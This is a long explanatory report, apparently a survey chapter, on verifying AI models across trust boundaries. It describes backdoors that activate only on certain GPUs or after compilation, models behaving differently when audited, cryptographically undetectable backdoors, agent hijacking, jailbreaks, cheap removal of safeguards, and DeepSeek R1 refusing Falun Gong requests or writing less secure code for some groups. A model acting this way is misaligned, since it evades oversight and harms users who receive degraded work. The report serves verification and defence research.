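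TEE.fail, which placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot, showed that this kind of attack doesn't need a state's resources. Baker and colleagues describe the longer security record of such hardware as "mixed at best". In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing (running programs on data that the machine's owner can't see) and for the keys that attestation relies on. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

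Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but usually not flaws in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but they acknowledge that some products have become more secure. Public methods for breaking the start-up protection of iPhones were once common but now work only on phones with software that is years out of date.

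Attestation is more useful in a building that both sides guard, because physical attacks require access to the chips. The prover would never be alone with the chips in the neutral data centre, but it might have unsupervised access in its own unless the verifier's cameras and inspectors prevented it. Harack and colleagues suggest using attestation and network hardware in parallel, so that a prover would have to defeat both to cheat.

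### What exists so far

As of late 2026, no state is publicly known to have built any of these shared computers. In the closest pilot, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations on chips with built-in security features. The pilot showed that a tester and a developer who are already cooperating can use the technology together, but it didn't test what happens when one of them is a state trying to cheat.

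*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds only partial evidence that any vendor offers attested inference, in which the hardware certifies which model produced an answer. Google and Amazon sell protected computing environments but don't offer this protection through their main AI services. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document an attested inference feature, although Anthropic helped publish a design for one in 2025. The survey suggests that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

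Several components of Cankaya's design exist separately. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a fixed circuit for this function, which nobody has built yet. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments on verified memory wiping. Cankaya has reproduced the exact output of a model with four billion parameters in software. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

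A *zero-knowledge proof* could eventually replace the shared computer. It lets the prover show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU. That may be fast enough for occasional checks, but the method doesn't yet reproduce the exact rounding of real accelerators.

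The least technical option, having international inspectors watch developers evaluate their own models, could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought it could start in less than a year. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure they were seeing the right model, but more access would make it easier for them to steal secrets.

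## Models that behave differently on different chips

Replaying a model's work on a second machine is a fair test only if untampered machines produce the same results, and often they don't. Two chips without any fault or hidden circuit can run the same files on the same input and get slightly different numbers. An attacker can build a model whose answer depends on that difference. The backdoor is then in the model, but only one type of chip activates it. If a trusted party moves the model to a clean machine with a different type of chip, the test can miss the backdoor.

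### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format can't store, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total becomes 0.

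A chip multiplies matrices by adding up thousands of products in parallel, and different chips group them differently, which can change the rounding. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905. Nvidia's software picks a different routine for each GPU, and the circuits that multiply matrices also round in undocumented ways that change between generations.

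Such errors are usually harmless, but a language model picks one token at a time, and when the top two are almost tied, an error can change which one it picks. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small language models on three types of GPU, always taking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the test, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems. One changed token can alter the rest of the answer, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it.

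### A picture on the boundary

An image classifier in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Rounding can change a picture's label only if the picture lies near the boundary between two regions, where two labels have nearly equal scores. Möller and colleagues altered models so that a boundary ran beside a chosen picture, then adjusted them slightly until two GPUs gave the picture different labels. The picture needs no patch or other visible trigger.

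The assumed attacker supplies the model or tampers with it before delivery, and knows that the victim tests it on one type of GPU and runs the service on another. Mixed hardware is common. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

The experiment covered three vision models and five configurations of Nvidia GPU, which make ten pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran the attack 100 times, each time with a new random picture. In 32-bit arithmetic, they report success rates above 94% for every pair but one, though a few pairs must have been slightly lower, since some of the averages in their results are 94% with a spread of several points. The exception was an A100 and a partitioned A100, which computed identical results for one of the models, leaving no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original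 performance.

An attacker can also make one GPU give the wrong label while all the others give the right one. This worked more than 90% of the time in most cases, but only 64% to 69% of the time for one model on three of the GPUs. Adding more pictures makes the attack harder, because each needs its own piece of the boundary. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time with up to four pictures and was ineffective with more.

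Möller and colleagues then tried four defences on the backdoored models.

| Defence | Effect on the backdoors |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the input | They survived changes of up to about 0.01% of each value, then failed quickly |
| Process several pictures together | Success stayed near 100% or fell to about 50%, 20% or zero, depending on the set-up |
| Switch to a mix of 16- and 32-bit arithmetic | About 25%, 20% and 10% still worked in the three models |
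| Train the model a little more on clean pictures | After one training step, 6% or fewer still worked; after three, fewer than 1% |

Further training worked best, and it suits a trusted party that intends to keep using the copy. It doesn't help a party that only has to return a verdict on the original model, because retraining produces a different model with a different hash.

### Blaming the wrong part

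A backdoor in a model's files can cause errors on one type of chip but not another, which can lead an inspector to blame the hardware. Suppose a company's camera system, which runs on A100s, mislabels a picture because of such a backdoor. The company sends the picture and the model to an inspector, who runs them on H100s that she has checked carefully. The hash of her copy matches, and her machine labels the picture correctly every time, so she concludes that the company's A100 is rigged. The company moves the model to an H100 and the error goes away, which seems to confirm this, since an A100 that secretly swapped the model's weights would have produced the same results. The A100 was sound, however, and the company is still running a model that contains the backdoor.

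The choice of chip would matter less in a routine inspection, because an inspector who doesn't know which picture the attacker chose is unlikely to test it on any machine. It matters more when the bad behaviour is common enough for ordinary tests to find, but only if they run on a chip that triggers it.

### A language model that writes worse code on one GPU

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a language model that changes its behaviour depending on the type of machine it runs on. It does this without any particular prompt, whereas some other models change their behaviour when something in the prompt suggests a test.

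The researchers first compared the internal values of the model Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including GPUs, TPUs and ordinary processors. They could distinguish all the platforms except for two pairs of processors. They then trained the model in two stages. The first amplified the tiny numerical differences into a clear internal signal of which platform the model was running on, and the second made the model's behaviour depend on that signal.

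The main demonstration used the larger Qwen3-8B, which wrote code for the same prompts on two GPUs. On the A100, 49.0% of its programs contained a security vulnerability. On the H200, 15.7% did, not far above the 11.8% measured before the second stage of training. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor with H200s would therefore see a fairly normal model, while customers with A100s would get about three times as many vulnerable programs.

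The prompts were difficult tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code anyway, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Loose and colleagues also ran one request at a time. They did not test whether the backdoor still works on a busy service, which processes many requests together and so changes the rounding.

Loose and colleagues tested some defences on a simpler version of the attack, which adds an invisible marker to the model's answers. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 1%, and so did deleting the smallest 10% of the weights. But this attacker had prepared the model for 16-bit arithmetic and did not expect either change. Möller and colleagues' attack worked in 32-bit arithmetic because they had designed it for that format. More digits make the rounding errors smaller, but the attacker can respond by moving the picture closer to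 the boundary. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, and Loose and colleagues leave attackers who plan for the defences to future work.

Software can activate a backdoor in the same way. A compiler for AI models merges and reorders operations to save time, which changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, made models that ignored a trigger before compilation and passed four backdoor detectors. After an official, unmodified compiler had processed them, the trigger worked every time. This complicates trusted redeployment, because if the trusted party's rebuilt code isn't identical to the original program, it may switch off the behaviour the inspector is looking for.

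### Choosing chips for the test

The simplest remedy is to inspect the model on the same type of chip that serves users. This conflicts with the best precaution against hidden circuits, which is to use chips from an unrelated supplier. An inspector worried about both problems has to test on each kind of chip. She also has to cover every type of chip in service, since an attacker can target just one.

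"The same type" of chip needs a strict definition. Cankaya found that two versions of the A100 computed identical results, but that the A40, from the same generation, did not match them. The H100 and H200 matched in that test, but Loose and colleagues could tell them apart 92% of the time using their marker, perhaps because the two studies used different software.

Testing on several types of chip may expose the backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. The inspector has to compare how often the model's output is harmful on each chip, not just whether its answers differ, because models without a backdoor often give different answers on different chips too. A gap between 49% and 16% would be obvious after a hundred programs on each GPU, if she thought to check the code for vulnerabilities.

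### Approximate replay

An inspector who replays recorded answers from the live service doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, but she has to decide how closely a replay must match the original. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most probable token.

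Their own method allows for some mismatch. The provider and the verifier agree on the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices of tokens. The verifier then measures how far each of the provider's tokens falls short of the one she would have picked, and averages this over many tokens. More than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The verifier can reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider has compressed the model's weights to four bits each.

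However, the verifier's tolerance has to cover every honest set-up. For one model, accepting both A100s and H200s made a small change to a sampling setting harder to detect. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that malicious changes can be as small as the normal errors of bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so no threshold separates the two without many false alarms. It recommends 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for verification.

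### Exact replay

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which won a best paper award at a workshop of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Cankaya tested what exact replay requires. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU with the same settings gave identical bits. The only exceptions came from routines that add partial results in whatever order they happen to arrive, which some models with heavily compressed weights used. Everything else that changed the rounding was something an operator can write down:

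1. the exact type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed form that the service uses
3. how the operator divides the model among several chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
5. how many requests the machine processes together at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the fifth adds one whole number per step. (If a machine reads new prompts and writes answers in the same step, the operator must also record which requests are at which stage and how long they are.)

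Some systems do not reproduce their outputs exactly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU matched the first run token for token, and the routine that caused the differences has not been identified. An operator would have to find and replace such routines before promising exact replay.

With these records, the verifier can repeat the work on the same type of GPU or imitate that GPU in software. Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how four types of Nvidia GPU round each number. In one test on a section of Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Badash and colleagues reproduced matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and needed to know only which GPU had done the work.

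Emulation lets an inspector see how a model behaves on an A100 without trusting an A100. It would also have kept her from blaming the camera company's chip. If the emulated A100 mislabels the picture, the fault is in the model. If only the real A100 does, the real machine is doing something its records leave out.

Emulation is slow, though. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking 3,200 answers a day from a large model would take at least 30 server processors. That is practical for spot checks, but not for the millions of test prompts an inspector might want to run. The emulator covers only Nvidia GPUs, and Cankaya tested it on a complete model only with short inputs on an A100. The emulator can't yet reproduce a proprietary routine that the H100 sometimes uses for inputs shorter than about 250 tokens. Most of the leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights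 for each token. Emulating them would require an extension that Cankaya expects to be straightforward.

An exact match also doesn't mean that an answer is safe. Loose and colleagues' model produces vulnerable code when it runs on an A100, so an operator who serves it on that chip and keeps honest records would pass every replay. Someone still has to read the recorded answers to find the vulnerabilities.

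### Making the chips agree

A trusted party that keeps the copy in service could instead remove the differences between chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposed storing most of the weights in 16 bits but doing the arithmetic in 32. When Cooper and colleagues tried this, at most 0.51% of the problems in any test still got different answers on different GPUs. They found that increasing the precision tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens only about tenfold, so no amount of extra precision eliminates them.

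They therefore wrote routines that add numbers in the same order on every GPU. The layers that do most of the model's arithmetic then gave identical bits on all three GPU types. Only one test problem still got a different answer, because attention, another part of the model, used the old routines. The new routines are slower because they avoid the GPU's fastest circuits.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter, and the results were identical on a processor and a GPU. Such a model has no rounding differences that could trigger a backdoor. But the conversion changes the model's arithmetic, and may disable a backdoor that still works in the original. The converted copy could then be safe to use, but its clean test results would be misleading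 about the model on the original machine.

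## Models moved from their supplier's servers to the user's own

Companies and governments already move models from the supplier's machines to their own, mostly to save money or protect data. For example, American companies run Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the US government has installed an American company's model on a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Users rarely inspect the chips before moving a model onto them.

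### What the move removes and what it keeps

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models through a website and an app, which send every question to DeepSeek's servers. According to CyberScoop, a House committee concluded in April 2025 that this made them "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". But DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so a user can download one and run it on any machine with enough memory.

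The supplier then no longer receives the user's prompts, so it can't log them. It also can't change the model silently, because the user's files keep the same hash until the user replaces them. It can't withdraw the model either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a downloaded model can stay in use even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

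Moving a model to the user's own servers doesn't change its weights or what it learned in training. The download also includes a tokenizer and a chat template, and sometimes program code that the user's machine runs when it loads the model. Weight files in Python's older "pickle" format can also run commands when opened, whereas the newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels. A careless download could therefore compromise the inspected machine.

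Running a model locally doesn't guarantee that data stays local. Although weights can't open a network connection themselves, an agent built on them can send data out if the user gives it a browser or an email account. Many companies also rent their servers, so they have to trust a cloud provider instead of the model's supplier.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this practice. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record, summarises their finding that companies use the models because they are cheap, effective and easy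 to customise.

The committees studied three companies, whose answers appear in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

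Nobody knows the full scale. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, but a single download may go unused or serve millions of people. Spending figures don't help much either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. In The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, Reuters reported that the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

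The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are worse in one respect, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which then retain the effects of its training with no disclosure of its origin. They want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

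The comparison with Huawei is weaker on two other points. A supplier that maintains network equipment can keep changing its software, but a model's supplier can't reach weights on a customer's server. According to IANS, the committees themselves acknowledged that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the model in the United States. A model can also be easier to replace than a radio tower. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

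The remaining concern is that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and moving the model doesn't address this. The public report has a classified annex, so the chairmen may have evidence they haven't published. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

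### What the US government found in the weights

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the evaluators ran the weights locally instead of using the supplier's service. Anyone who hosted the same models would therefore be exposed to the weaknesses they found.

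One test measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the evaluators used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

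These results don't show that DeepSeek planted anything. A company that spends less on safety training will produce a model that is easier to trick, and Chinese rules on political content could explain the narratives. The evaluation also had a political purpose. It was a response to a White House plan to promote American AI, and the commerce secretary announced the evaluation with the words "American AI dominates".

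Later results were more mixed and show that poor resistance to hijacking is not a fixed trait of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

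The assessment also shows that moving a model to other servers for a fair test takes care. CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, using three types of Nvidia GPU. It chose the compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to serve, and used the settings Z.ai recommends. It first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out a faulty set-up. Even so, it cautions that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

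The comparison with American models was uneven. CAISI tested those models through their suppliers' services, which included extra filters around the model for the security and safeguard tests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The results are a fair guide for a customer choosing between the two products as supplied, but a less useful guide to the weights themselves. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 can add its own filters.

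It can also remove the model's safeguards. According to the House report, somebody cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. Removing the safeguards may not even be necessary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass them 64–100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. These findings concern what users might do with the model. A company that only wants a customer-service assistant has more reason to worry about hijacking, or about what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

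### Does DeepSeek write worse code for some people?

The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. The American security company CrowdStrike published one such test in November 2025. It ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

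CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of the surrounding text, some of which said who the code was for or where they were. It sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. With no added context, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike described it as almost 50%.

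CrowdStrike also picked the Tibet figure from among about 120 variants. Each variant had only 250 answers, so its measured rate would vary by chance. If every variant had a true rate of 19% and the answers were independent, the highest measured rate would still be around 25%. The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline suggests. It is also much smaller than in the model that Loose and colleagues built to write worse code on one GPU, where the rates were 49% and 16%.

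The refusals are harder to explain by chance. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the whole program and then refused. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that learns to treat certain groups negatively might also do worse work for them. Other researchers have similarly found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly elsewhere. Other possible explanations are that the model saw poorer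 code alongside some of these words in its training data, or that an unusual detail in a prompt distracts it.

A saboteur would probably have chosen something less conspicuous. An increase from 19% to 27% gives an attacker little control over which programs are vulnerable, and a suspicious tester would try the trigger words early. But CrowdStrike's test can't rule out a subtler backdoor with a trigger nobody has guessed. The company also has an interest in alarming results, because it sells protection against the kind of risk it reported. That concern is smaller because it tested public weights, so anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the test.

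Political behaviour can also depend on the language of the question, as CAISI found in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. An American company that tested such a model only in English could therefore miss behaviour that its Chinese-speaking customers would see.

### An American model at Los Alamos

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models secret, so installing one on somebody else's computer required an agreement. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the supercomputer.

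Vox later reported that OpenAI's representatives had brought the weights of a newer model, o3, to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Carrying the weights by hand protected them from interception on a network. A hash could have confirmed that the files on Venado matched those that left OpenAI, but neither hand delivery nor a hash would show how the model behaves.

The laboratory runs the machine and later moved it to a classified network. The laboratory's prompts therefore don't reach OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also can't update the model as it does for customers of its own service, so any new version has to come in through the laboratory. The laboratory owns the machine but not necessarily the model, and the two organisations' announcements don't explain whether it may retrain the weights or study them in detail.

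The announcements also do not describe any inspection of Venado's chips or any search of the weights for hidden behaviour. Venado was already in place, and it runs on Nvidia chips that the laboratory had bought for scientific computing. The safety measure OpenAI announced was that staff with security clearances would review proposed uses of the model in nuclear security and advise on safety. The laboratory may have done more in secret. On the public record, the installation is a case of trusted redeployment in which the trust rests on the supplier's reputation and the laboratory's guards.

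### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also distrust a domestic supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems.

The government argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once Claude was running inside a classified system. It said it had no remote off switch, and that any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider. It also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public position on how the military should use AI.

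In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

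Moving the model deals with only one of two kinds of "influence", a supplier's ability to switch the model off or replace it. The supplier needs access to the running system to do this, so the Pentagon can prevent it by running a fixed copy on its own machines and controlling every update. If Anthropic's description of the classified systems is right, this had largely happened already.

The supplier also influences the model through training, before delivery. It decides what the model will refuse, and could in principle plant a backdoor. That influence stays in the copy even if the supplier never accesses the machine again. The Pentagon will also want newer versions, and each one gives the supplier another chance to influence the model. This part of the government's case is harder to answer, but it would apply equally to OpenAI or any other company that trains a model for the military. It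 therefore doesn't explain why the government should single out Anthropic, unless Anthropic's open disagreement makes it more likely to use that influence. The California court instead saw the disagreement as a reason to suspect the Pentagon's motives.

### Controlling a machine without understanding the model

In each of these cases, the user gained more control over the machine than knowledge of the model.

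| Model and user | Who runs the machine | How the supplier could still change the model | Who can examine the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, ordinary users | DeepSeek | At any time | DeepSeek, and anyone who downloads the published version |
| Qwen, Airbnb | A provider in the United States | Only through a new version that Airbnb chooses to install | Anyone |
| o3, Los Alamos | The laboratory | Only through a new version that the laboratory accepts | OpenAI; the laboratory's rights are not public |
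| Claude, the Pentagon | The government and its cloud provider | Disputed; Anthropic says only through approved updates | Anthropic; the government's rights are not public |

Airbnb's model comes from a company in a rival state, yet Airbnb can examine it far more freely than the Pentagon can examine Claude, judging by the public record. But access to a model's files isn't always enough to explain its behavior. Anyone can download R1, and it is still uncertain why it writes worse code for Tibet.

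Control does make it easier to build up knowledge about a model. As long as the files and the way the user runs them stay the same, earlier test results still apply, and users in different places can pool their results. On a supplier's service, an update could suddenly make all those results out of date.

Running a model on their own servers also lets users limit the harm from behaviour that nobody has discovered. A company can keep a customer-service model off the internet, or run every program that a coding model writes through a separate security check. The check would catch many of R1's vulnerable programs, whether they came from sabotage, political training or chance. These restrictions work less well for an agent that needs broad access to be useful, because the user has to decide in advance which of its actions are safe.

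A fixed copy also keeps its faults. When a supplier repairs a weakness, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in emails, customers of its service get the repair at once. A user with a private copy has to install the new version and start testing again, or keep the old one and its known weakness.

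## Searching a complete copy for hidden behaviour

Suppose the trusted party has clean chips, a complete copy of the model and as much time as it wants. Its inspector can examine every weight, run the model on any input and pause it partway to look at its internal values. But training produces weights without explaining what they do, so she can't read them as she would read a program. A supplier can also use cryptography to hide something in them.

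### Backdoors protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company knows how to make the model approve any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants.

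In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers 1 or −1, and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is *black-box* undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the two apart by sending inputs and seeing the answers. It is *white-box* undetectable if none can do so even with the full description of the model, including every weight.

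Their black-box construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The company adds a small circuit to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. This works with any classifier. Without the secret key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree, even by reading the weights. An inspector might notice the circuit in the weights, because the construction doesn't hide it, and she could reject the model for containing something unexplained, but she couldn't trigger the backdoor.

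The white-box construction hides the backdoor from her completely, but only for certain training methods. The main one is *random Fourier features*, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. The method picks that layer's weights at random, leaves them unchanged and fits only the final layer. The resulting classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right),$$

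where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and the $w_i$ come from training. The attacker follows the method exactly but rigs the random numbers. The $g_i$ look like ordinary noise, except that along one secret direction their values fall into thin, evenly spaced layers. The attacker can then choose a key $k$ for which every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a half, ignoring whole numbers. Adding $k$ to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle. That reverses the sign of each one, and so reverses the model's answer.

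An inspector present during training could have supplied the random numbers herself, but one who receives a finished copy cannot. Her one chance is to obtain an application from both before and after the company altered it. The key is the same for every input, so subtracting one version from the other reveals it. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because each message needs a new signature.

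Long training runs adjust all the weights in today's large models, so the white-box result doesn't apply to them directly. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They proved that the signature backdoor can, because any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later wrote a cryptographic trigger directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An inspector can't set off that trigger without the key, but this is a weaker guarantee than having weights that look honest.

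### Whether the assumptions still hold

These proofs all depend on certain problems being hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The signature backdoor needs only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs them too, and would be insecure if they didn't exist.

The random-features backdoor relies on a variant of a problem called *learning with errors*, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes many random lists $a$, each with the remainder when $a \cdot s$ plus a small error is divided by a fixed number $q$. The task is to recover $s$, or just to distinguish the published values from random ones. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but a method for solving typical cases with errors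 would also give a quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on such problems being hard.

One of lattice cryptography's two scares in 2026 was a possible fast quantum attack on a related problem. It "made everyone freak out for about a week", according to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. According to an update in the episode's notes, the attack appears to have failed, and the paper *Beyond LWE* (October 2026) treats a break of that problem as counterfactual. Even a working quantum attack would help only an inspector with a large quantum computer.

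The other scare came from a real but narrower attack, found with AI assistance, which led the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, to withdraw it from an international standards process. In the view of Léo Ducas, one of the researchers involved, HAWK's design was less secure than hoped, but the underlying mathematics had not failed (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). The assumption behind the random-features backdoor therefore still stands as of early December 2026.

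A second white-box construction, for a different type of one-layer network, relies on the conjecture that the *planted clique* problem is hard to solve. The problem is to find a hidden group of people who all know one another in a large random network of acquaintances. Nobody has refuted the conjecture, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* bases an encryption scheme partly on it.

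Attackers with less control over training can't get this kind of protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Most published attacks on language models work this way. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from examples. An inspector with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for her to learn with that procedure is also too hard for the model.

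Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the inspector's reconstruction both worked when the secret key was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the inspector needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a full copy of the weights doesn't include any. A dishonest developer can also avoid the restriction by writing the backdoor directly into the weights.

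### Removing a backdoor without finding it

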